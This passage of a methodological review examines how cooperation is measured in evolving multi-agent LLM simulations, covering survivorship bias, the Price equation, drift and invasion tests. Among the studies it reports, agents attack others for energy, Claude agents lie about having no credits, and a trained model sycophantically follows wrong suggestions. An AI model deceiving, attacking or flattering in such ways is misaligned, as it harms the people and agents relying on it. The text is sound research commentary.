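| Rob | 3 | 0 |

If g = 2, these are the payoffs of the donation game. If g = 4, it is a harmony game, because whatever the partner does, gathering earns 1 more than robbing. An agent that robs whenever robbing has the higher payoff would rob every time in the poor environment (g = 2) but have a perfect record for peace in the rich one (g = 4).

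Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put LLM agents on a grid where they could gather energy, share it, reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy. In a long simulation with energy sources, GPT-4o agents shared often and attacked occasionally. The researchers then placed two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and nothing to gather. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of these trials and two Gemini models in 50%, while the other five models never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3% of trials.

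The published percentages are consistent with only six trials per model, and telling GPT-4o that the situation was a game cut its attack rate to 16.7%. The agents were competing over a fixed stock of energy, so sharing could not make them better off in total. Still, the trials revealed large differences between models, which might not have appeared in a rich environment where the agents stayed peaceful.

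Abundant resources can also change what a high survival score means. In the fishing experiment by Gupta and colleagues, selfish groups of simple rule-based agents did better than altruistic ones in the rich lake, where restraint could be fatal.

### Sharing the rewards

Experimenters can remove a dilemma by making agents share their rewards. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, let each agent keep a fraction s of its own reward and divide the rest equally among the others. If the two players of a donation game do this, donating costs the donor sc but returns (1 − s)b to it. Donating is therefore selfishly best when

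s < b/(b + c)

With b = 3 and c = 1, the threshold is 75%. If the players split their combined payoff equally, two cooperators earn 2 each, a cooperator and a defector earn 1 each, and two defectors earn nothing. Equal sharing therefore turns a prisoner's dilemma into a harmony game.

The self-interest level is the largest fraction of their own reward that agents can keep while still preferring to cooperate. It is useful to report alongside a cooperation index because it indicates how hard the dilemma is. Willis and colleagues estimated it by training seven agents selfishly and then gradually making them share more. The level was 29–33% in Commons Harvest, where agents can destroy patches of apples by overharvesting, and 25–29% in Clean Up, where apples grow only if someone cleans a river. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) predicts that the level will fall as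 the number of players rises, other things being equal.

Sharing all rewards does not guarantee a high score. *SocialJax* (2025), a paper that presents a set of test environments, notes that a shared reward makes it hard for agents to learn which of their actions helped and lets lazy agents benefit from others' work.

### What a lone defector would gain

Researchers can check for a dilemma by replacing one cooperator with a defector and measuring how much the defector gains. A Schelling diagram extends this check by plotting how the average payoffs for cooperating and defecting change with the number of other agents that cooperate.

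Willis and colleagues used such diagrams to confirm that Commons Harvest and Clean Up are dilemmas, but found that a third environment, Externality Mushrooms, is not. Eating a red mushroom there gives an agent 1 point, while eating a green one gives all five agents 0.4 points each. Even a selfish agent can benefit from giving up the extra points and choosing green, because eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, and the agent gets a share of the points when others eat the new green ones.

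Agents trained with all five players from the start did not discover this. They ate almost nothing but red mushrooms and earned little. They had failed to find the strategy that was best for themselves, though an observer might have blamed a social dilemma.

*OpenSocialJax* (2026) ran the test with LLM agents whose prompts differed only in whether they assigned a cooperative or a self-interested role. In its version of the river-cleaning game, an agent could gain by defecting when four others cooperated. But a lone cooperator among defectors earned more than it would have by defecting, because no apples grow unless somebody cleans. Even purely selfish agents can therefore be expected to do some cleaning.

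A defector may do badly against the existing population because the game never rewards defection, or because the other agents retaliate. Also testing it against agents that always cooperate helps distinguish these explanations. The table shows the results for the donation game with ten-round matches and for the path-clearing game. All three populations have a cooperation rate of 100% before the defector arrives.

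| Population | Defector's gain against fixed cooperators | Defector's gain against the actual population |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperators, donation game | +10 | +10 |
| Tit-for-tat players, donation game | +10 | −17 |
| Unconditional cooperators, path-clearing game | −5 | −5 |

Only the tit-for-tat players have a strategy that protects cooperation when there is a temptation to defect. Defectors could exploit the first population, and players in the third have no temptation to defect.

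Testing a lone defector among cooperators misses some social dilemmas. In a stag hunt, a lone defector gains nothing, but defection can persist once it is common. *SocialJax* reports a case where an agent does better by cooperating if all the others cooperate. The test should therefore also cover populations of mostly defectors.

In *Same Method, Different Task* (Downes, Milletich and Hirst, 2026), groups of four LLM agents drew supplies from a shared store for eight periods. All 135 groups survived without the store collapsing, but they could not have failed, because agents received everything they asked for even if the store was empty, and an empty store automatically refilled to 10% of its capacity. Groups that always took the maximum would also have survived.

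Downes and colleagues acknowledge that their environment "contains no commons dilemma". In one condition, each agent started with a reserve of 50 units and paid 20 per period, so it had to draw at least 13.75 per period on average to survive all eight periods. Of the 60 Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents, 13 went bankrupt because they drew too little, 13.4 on average. Drawing more would have helped them without hurting anybody. A defector's gain would have been positive here too, even though the agents' restraint helped nobody and so was not cooperation.

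*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (2021) used a regression to test for a dilemma, in which agents that cooperate more earn less than others, but groups that cooperate more earn more in total. This test can be applied to recorded behaviour, but it can mislead if more capable agents both cooperate more and earn more.

### Fewer meetings

A cooperation rate can rise even though no agent changes its strategy and agents cooperate fewer times. Suppose five agents always donate, five never do, and b = 3 and c = 1 as before.

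| Who meets | Meetings | Donations | Cooperation rate | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair once | 45 | 45 of 90 | 50% | 90 |
| Three pairs of donors, by chance | 3 | 6 of 6 | 100% | 12 |
| Every pair of donors once | 10 | 20 of 20 | 100% | 40 |

When only three pairs of donors happen to meet, the cooperation rate doubles but the population loses 87% of its payoff. If nobody met, the rate would be undefined (0/0), but an index based on the absence of defections would still give a perfect score.

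The donors in the last row might have fewer meetings because they learned to avoid defectors, which is a way of sustaining cooperation rather than an artefact. Each donor's payoff rises from 3 to 8, while the defectors' falls from 15 to zero. The cooperation rate is the same as in the second row, so researchers should also report how many meetings took place and which agents met. They could then remove any restrictions on meeting and see whether donors still avoid defectors.

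### Counting only the survivors

Deaths can also raise the cooperation rate. Suppose six strong agents cooperate with one another but exploit four weak ones, which always cooperate. If every pair meets once, 66 of the 90 decisions are cooperative, or 73%. Each strong agent earns 22 and each weak one earns nothing. If the weak agents then starve, all 30 decisions among the survivors are cooperative and the rate is 100%.

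The survivors are no kinder than before and would treat a new weak agent the same way. Equality also rises from 0.6 to 1, unless the four dead agents are counted with a payoff of zero. Total payoff falls from 132 to 60. Reporting deaths and population size would show what had happened.

Pasichnyk (2026), in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, saw a similar effect in a survival game with 16 agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agents could gather food, trade or attack, and died if they could not pay a food cost each turn. The experiments raised this cost from 2 to 7:

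| Food cost per turn | Completed trades | Social actions (% of all actions) | Attacks | Survivors | Turns played |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (two runs) | 11 and 12 | 2.8 and 4.4 | 76 and 85 | 3 and 4 | 60 |
| 4 | 12 | 3.9 | 63 | 2 | 60 |
| 5 | 29 | 8.4 | 61 | 2 | 60 |
| 6 | 16 | 6.5 | 39 | 1 | 58 |
| 7 | 8 | 9.5 | 19 | 1 | 20 |

The highest food cost produced the largest share of social actions and the fewest attacks, but only one agent survived and the game ended after 20 turns. The agents took 201 actions, compared with 648 at the lowest cost. Attacks made up about 9% of actions, compared with 12% or 13% at lower costs, so the number of attacks fell mostly because fewer agents were alive to make them.

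Pasichnyk recognises the shrinking denominator and relies on the number of trades instead, concluding that cooperation peaks under medium pressure. But the number of trades also depends on how long the agents live. From the lowest cost to the highest, the number of trades fell while their share of actions doubled from about 2% to 4%. The peak of 29 trades also comes from a single run.

Counting only survivors can also make agents look less cooperative. In the experiment by Downes and colleagues, the surviving agents later stated how much they would draw in various situations. The most restrained agents had already gone bankrupt, so their answers were missing.

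### Two crimes and a 98% vote

*Emergence World*, released in May 2026, is a larger example. Its developer, Emergence AI, ran five worlds of ten agents each for up to 15 days. Four worlds used a single model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth mixed all four. Agents could die, but nobody copied the successful ones, and no new agents appeared. The experiment therefore did not test how selection affects cooperation, but it does illustrate problems of measurement.

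In the GPT-5-mini world, agents committed only two crimes. According to the developer's post on *Emergence World*, they also failed to do what they needed to survive, and all ten died within seven days. They cast no votes and declared about one of the 90 possible relationships. This resembles the example of the isolated agents, whose record was peaceful because they had little to do with one another. The full report on *Emergence World* labels this world "dysfunction", although under the report's rubric, that category applies only to populations that are still intact.

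Crime totals also depend on how long agents survive. The Gemini and Grok worlds both averaged about 46 crimes a day, but the Gemini agents lasted all 15 days, while the Grok agents were all dead after about four. Gemini's total was therefore 683 and Grok's 183, which makes Grok look much less violent than the daily rate does. In the mixed world, crime rose quickly and then levelled off. The report suggests the agents may have developed some restraint, but the developer's post notes that seven of the ten agents died when crime levelled off.

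All ten agents in the Claude world survived, with no recorded crimes. Angelo (2026), in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest*, described the result as a largely stable democratic society. But the crime count covers only punches, thefts and arson. An audit of the agents' accounts found 18 cases in which Claude agents falsely claimed to have no credits when asking for some, more than in any other world.

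That comparison needs the same correction for time as the crime totals. Eighteen false claims over 150 agent-days is 0.12 per agent per day. The Grok world's four claims came from at most about 40 agent-days, a rate of at least about 0.10. A lie told to five agents also counts as five false claims, so these figures are weak evidence that Claude agents were the most deceptive.

The Claude agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, and 98% of the votes were in favour. In the post, the developer describes this as a "rubber-stamp dynamic", although the prompts included an instruction not to vote for everything. The voting rule may partly explain the high approval rate. A proposal needed the support of seven of the ten agents, and the proposer's own vote counted automatically, so it passed as soon as six others voted for it. The three remaining agents then had no reason to vote, and any objections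 they had went unrecorded.

If nine agents had voted on every proposal, they would have cast 522 votes. Only 332 votes were cast, about 325 of them in favour, so support among all eligible voters could have been anywhere from 62% to 99%. Even unanimous support would not show that the agents had overcome a conflict of interest, because all ten ran on the same model and may have had the same goals. According to the report, agents may also disobey the rules they pass.

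These figures come from one representative run of each world. Emergence AI ran each setup several times and says the broad outcomes were consistent but the numbers varied. It also says its definitions of crime and governance are imperfect, and it makes no causal claims about the models.

The mixed world hints at how Claude agents respond to being attacked, which their perfect record among peaceful neighbours in the Claude-only world could not show. Kade, a Claude agent, committed no violations in 1,826 actions in the Claude-only world. In the mixed world, a Gemini agent burned down Kade's home twice, and Kade threatened it once and stole from it twice. These were Kade's only violations in 4,122 actions there. This looks like retaliation, but a single episode cannot establish that Kade followed a reciprocal strategy.

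## Separating selection from biased copying and chance

The cooperation rate can rise from one generation to the next even while selection works against cooperation. The language model that rewrites the strategies may make them more cooperative, or cooperative agents in a small population may leave more copies by chance.

### The Price equation

George Price's equation of 1970 came up earlier as a way to separate the growth of whole groups from changes inside them. It also separates selection from changes made during copying:

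change in the mean of z = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z is an agent's trait, such as the fraction it donates, and w is the number of copies it leaves divided by the population's average number. Δz is the difference in z between an agent's copies and the agent itself. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive if agents with more of the trait leave more copies. E(w Δz) is the average change in z during copying, weighted by how many copies each agent leaves. Frank (2011) calls the covariance the selection bias and the average change the transmission bias in *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection*.

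Suppose a language model rewrites every copied strategy so that it donates 0.25 more than its parent:

| Parent donates | Copies | Copies donate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.45 and 0.45 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.65 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.85 |
| 0.8 | 0 | none |

The parents' mean generosity is 0.50. Exact copies would have a mean of (2 × 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6)/4 = 0.35, so selection changes the mean by −0.15. Rewriting adds 0.25, which brings the new mean to 0.60. Average generosity rises by 0.10 even though the least generous agent left the most copies and the most generous left none.

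An increase of 0.25 per generation can't last, because no agent can donate more than it has. If each rewrite instead moves a strategy a fifth of the way towards donating 0.8, while selection lowers the mean by 0.05 every generation, the mean settles at 0.60. Each generation, selection lowers it to 0.55 and rewriting raises it back to 0.60. Cooperation would look high and stable throughout the experiment.

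Researchers can calculate both terms if they record which agents each copy came from. In the donor game run by Vallinder and Hughes, every newcomer read the strategies of all six survivors, so all six count equally as its parents. The selection term is the survivors' mean donation minus the mean of all twelve agents. The copying term is half the amount by which the newcomers' mean donation exceeds the survivors' mean, because newcomers make up half of the next generation. In Claude's best run, newcomers were often more generous than survivors, so the copying term would often have been positive.

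Conditional strategies complicate this analysis. A reciprocator donates more when its partners become more generous, so its donations can rise even if its strategy is copied word for word. That rise would appear in the equation as a change during copying. To avoid this, researchers can test every strategy against the same fixed set of partners and use the result as z.

### What rewriting does without selection

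Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, studied repeated rewriting in isolation. They passed 20 human-written texts through chains of 50 rewrites, with five chains per text for each model and instruction. The instruction was to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. The researchers measured the toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length of the resulting texts.

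To test whether different texts converged, they fitted a straight line predicting a property's final value in a chain from its initial value. If the line is flat, the starting text makes no difference and every chain tends towards the same value, which they call an attractor. Attraction was stronger for toxicity than for length, and stronger under open-ended instructions than under restrictive ones. Texts after many rewrites also often differed from those after one, so checking a single rewrite for bias may not be enough.

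These texts were not strategies, and nobody measured how cooperative they were. Still, many evolutionary experiments use open-ended instructions. For example, the instructions in the simulated market study described below let the model add or remove constraints and "change the framing or properties" of a prompt.

Asking a language model to mutate traits in both directions does not guarantee unbiased mutations. In *An evolutionary model of personality traits related to cooperative behavior*, Suzuki and Arita (2024) evolved one-sentence personality descriptions for agents playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma. When a personality mutated, they asked Llama 2 to make it either more cooperative or more selfish, choosing the direction at random. Cooperation averaged 31% over 15 trials of 1,000 generations with 30 agents each, compared with 50% in a control where mutations flipped individual moves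 in a strategy.

Random flips without selection would also average 50%, since they turn cooperation into defection as often as the reverse, so the 50% need not mean that cooperation partly succeeded. The 31% is harder to interpret. The starting personalities ranged from cooperating in about 10% of situations to about 70%, so a population drifting between these extremes might well average less than 50% without any selection. A run with randomly chosen parents would have provided the missing baseline.

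Sometimes the rewriting model also receives information about what succeeded. In *Beyond Static Evaluation* (2026), a study of strategies for adversarial games, the model received the current program and feedback on how it had done against each opponent. Its changes were therefore directed, and strategies could improve during copying even if the experimenters chose parents at random. The newcomers in the donor game likewise received the survivors' scores. A neutral condition for such experiments has to remove or shuffle the scores as well as choose survivors and parents at random. A further run with real scores but random survivors and parents would show how much strategies improve through the model's directed changes.

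### A market with a neutral condition

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* is the best example so far of how to include such a control, although it measures accuracy and the number of tokens (pieces of text) the agents produce, rather than cooperation. Each run had 20 agents and lasted 25 rounds. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. In every round they had to solve the same arithmetic problem, which involved multiplying five-digit numbers.

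Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for every answer. One market fined agents 500 for each wrong answer. Another charged 1 unit per output token, with no fine for wrong answers. Agents whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt, and the simulation replaced them with agents using rewritten copies of prompts from the five most profitable survivors. The neutral condition had no money. Each round, the simulation removed two random agents and chose the parents of their replacements at random.

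The researchers ran each condition ten times. The last column shows the average number of founding prompts, out of 20, that still had descendants at the end.

| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round | Founding lineages left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors cost money | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 5.1 |
| Tokens cost money | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.3 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 6.7 |

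Selection may not account for the whole 57-point rise in accuracy in the first market, because accuracy also rose by 29 points in the neutral condition, where nothing was selected. This smaller rise apparently occurred because rewriting tended to produce prompts that called for more careful work. It was not statistically significant after a correction for the study's twelve tests, which raised its p-value (the probability of a change at least this large if only chance were at work) from 0.039 to 0.117. With ten runs, however, a real bias in rewriting could easily fail to reach significance, and the paper does not rule one out.

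Final accuracy was significantly higher when errors cost money than in the neutral condition. When tokens cost money, both final accuracy and token use were significantly lower than in the neutral condition. Token use increased in the accuracy market, but the increase was not significantly different from the neutral result, so it may have come from rewriting alone.

Subtracting the neutral result from the others gives only a rough estimate of selection's effect. In the accuracy market, about 19 new agents per run went on to answer a question, compared with 48 in the neutral condition. Prompts in the accuracy market were therefore rewritten fewer times, so rewriting probably contributed less than 29 points there. The comparison would be fairer if each condition had the same number of replacements.

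The design also rules out deliberate adaptation as a cause of changes relative to the neutral condition, because neither the agents nor the rewriting model knew the payment rules or received feedback. A donor game with the same precautions would be a much better test of whether selection favours generosity than anything published so far.

### Traits that nobody rewards

When tokens cost money, selection severely reduced accuracy, even though there was no penalty for wrong answers or extra charge for correct ones. Accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82 across all 1,751 agents. Agents that wrote out their working used more tokens and made fewer mistakes, so removing the expensive agents also removed the accurate ones. One surviving agent's prompt included the instruction "silence is mandatory".

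Biologists call such traits correlated, and the Price equation shows how selection on one changes the other. Suppose the number of copies depends only on a trait y, such as token use, so that w = 1 + β(y − ȳ), where ȳ is the population average and β is the strength of selection. For any other trait z, the selection term is then

Cov(w, z) = β Cov(y, z)

If y and z tend to go together, z changes even though it has no effect on survival.

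*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) applies the equation to reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded answers more probable. It treats each prompt-answer pair as a member of a population and each training step as a generation. In one experiment, a small Qwen model answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with another person's suggested answer. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the suggestions were right at least half the time during training, the trained model followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test.

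Cooperation could change in the same way. An agent that checks its partner's record before donating probably uses more tokens than one that always refuses, so a market that charges for tokens might eliminate conditional cooperators even if it doesn't charge for cooperation itself. Cooperation could also spread if the prompts that make agents good at a paid task happen to make them generous.

Researchers can't detect this problem with a neutral condition, because selection is responsible for the change. They have to alter the trait by itself. Soubki and colleagues describe a 1982 experiment in which Malte Andersson trimmed the tails of some male widowbirds and glued the feathers onto others. The males with lengthened tails mated more successfully. Researchers could run a similar test on LLM agents by editing only the part of an evolved prompt that concerns generosity, then checking whether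 the edited agent leaves more or fewer copies.

### Chance in small populations

The selection term in the Price equation can differ from zero by chance. In the example with four agents, suppose one random agent leaves two copies, another leaves none and the remaining two leave one each. There are twelve ways to choose the agent with two copies and the agent with none, and one is the case in the table. Selection would therefore seem to reduce generosity by 0.15 one time in twelve even if donations had no effect on copying.

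Such accidents accumulate over generations, a process called drift. If nothing affects copying, each of N agents is equally likely to become the ancestor of the whole later population, so a variant that starts in one agent takes over with probability 1/N. If three of twelve agents start out generous and copying is exact, generosity takes over in 25% of runs. The chance that at least one of five runs ends in full generosity is then 76%, so it is risky to draw conclusions from the best run alone.

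In the market study's neutral condition, about 13 of the 20 founding prompts had no descendants left after 25 rounds. In eight of the ten runs where tokens cost money, all the final agents descended from a single founder. Anything unusual in that founder's prompt could have spread through the population along with the instruction to be brief.

For this reason the researchers treated each run, rather than each agent, as one data point. Agents in the same run share ancestors, so counting them separately exaggerates the evidence. If m agents in each run have a correlation of ρ with one another, n runs contain about as much information as

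nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent agents. With ten runs of 20 agents and ρ = 0.9, the 200 agents are worth about 11. If the members of each population are almost identical, adding more agents to a run hardly helps, whereas another run adds nearly a full data point.

The donor game's main experiment had five runs per model, which is very few by this standard. By chance alone, all five would move in the same direction 1 time in 16, or about 6%. GPT-4o's decline in all five runs is therefore not quite significant at the usual 5% level, judging by direction alone. With ten runs, the probability that all would move in the same direction by chance is 0.2%.

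Runs may also differ because of their first generation, as Vallinder and Hughes suspected was the case for the Claude populations. *Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language* (2024) describes five trials in which short personality descriptions evolved over 40 rounds of selection. The outcome depended on the initial pool of personalities, but different strategies also emerged from similar pools. Starting several runs from each of several initial populations would separate the effect of the first generation from that of later chance events. Differences between runs with the same start must come from chance, while consistent differences between starts would show that the first generation matters.

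When an experiment stops can matter just as much. In the trial that Suzuki and Arita describe in detail, cooperation stayed near 5% until about generation 300 and peaked at 75% around generation 850. Fifty generations later, it had fallen to 15%. A ten-generation experiment could have ended in any of these phases.

### Choosing among ready-made types

Some experiments avoid biased rewriting by letting selection act on existing strategies or instructions. In the May version of *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, a mutation replaced a user's model or attitude with a random alternative. With two attitudes, "collective" and "selfish", mutation pushes the population towards an even split, so the baseline for each is 50%. In the large public goods game, the final collective share was 10%, which is good evidence that selection worked against the collective instruction.

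But these experiments show only which of the existing types spreads. In the repeated games of Willis and colleagues, for example, the researchers had a model write cooperative strategies before the games began. The success of those strategies shows that cooperation can beat the other strategies in the set, but not that evolution would have produced it.

An experiment can show that cooperation arose only if it starts without cooperation and allows new strategies to appear. Suzuki and Arita's experiment came close, since cooperation recovered from about 5% in the trial they describe in detail. But the starting population included cooperative personalities, and half of all mutation requests were for more cooperation. Mutation could therefore reintroduce cooperative personalities without selection, although selection may have determined which of them spread.

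### Adding defectors to an evolved population

An invasion test checks whether a population can sustain the cooperation it has evolved. Researchers save the evolved population, replace a few of its members with defectors, and let play and copying continue. If the population has an effective defence, the defectors dwindle and cooperation recovers. The test is more informative than measuring what a lone defector earns, because defectors may spread at first and still lose later. In the earlier example with tit-for-tat players, defectors grew from 25% to 47% of the population before dying out.

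*The Evolution of Lying in a Spatially-Explicit Prisoner's Dilemma Model*, a 2026 study of simple rule-based agents, shows the basic procedure. It first calculated whether a single invader would have at least a 50% chance of replacing a neighbour in a uniform population. A lying defector met this criterion in every type of community. A simulation then confirmed that lying defectors could take over a population of truthful ones. The calculation is only a guide, because an invader with slightly better than even odds may still die out.

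With LLM agents, the test also needs controls for biased copying and chance. If the rewriting model makes the inserted defectors more cooperative, cooperation will recover even if no resident has withheld help from them. Repeating the test with exact copies rules this out. As in the lone-defector test, researchers should also insert the same defectors among unconditional cooperators. Inserting extra copies of residents shows how often newcomers spread by chance.

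Researchers need to repeat the insertion many times. In the earlier example with ten agents and weak selection, a lone defector took over about 6% of the time among tit-for-tat players and 17% among unconditional cooperators. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level, researchers would need about 130 insertions into each population. They could start all of these from the same saved prompts, but the result would then apply only to one evolved population, so they would need other runs to show that it was typical.

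In Jha and colleagues' mutation-free experiment with machine-code programs, which they call an "invasion assay", replicators and thieves had to establish themselves among random programs at the same time. The experiment therefore did not test whether an evolved cooperative population could resist thieves that arrived later.

*Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game* (2026) comes closer with LLM agents. Over 30 generations, a language model rewrote the rules of an attacking faction called Red, playing against cooperators that did not attack. Red did worse than the cooperators, with a mean advantage of −0.27. In a variant, attacks by a lone agent succeeded 5% of the time instead of 25%, while attacks with an ally next to the target succeeded 60%. Red's mean advantage fell to −0.66, and it matched or beat the cooperators in only one of the 30 generations.

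Red discovered that attacking in clusters was more effective, but the rewriting model could not reliably coordinate several agents on one target. The cooperators may therefore have been safe because their opponents were poorly designed. A more capable model might have found rules that worked, so passing an invasion test shows only that a population can resist the defectors used in that test. Red's average advantage also does not show whether attackers would have replaced cooperators if both had competed to leave copies.

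Zhu and colleagues added a defector to their gossip experiment, but the experiment involved no copying. Nobody seems to have published the full test with LLM agents, which would mean evolving a cooperative population, inserting defectors and letting selection continue.

The donor game would be a good place to test whether defectors can invade a cooperative population. The evolved Claude strategy donates at most 89% of its resources, with the amount based mostly on what the recipient gave last time. In a population that otherwise gives 89%, it would give about 40% to an agent that never donates. This defector receives less than half of what the others do, but it keeps everything it gets. The population's high average donation is not enough to tell whether that penalty is large enough to keep defectors out.
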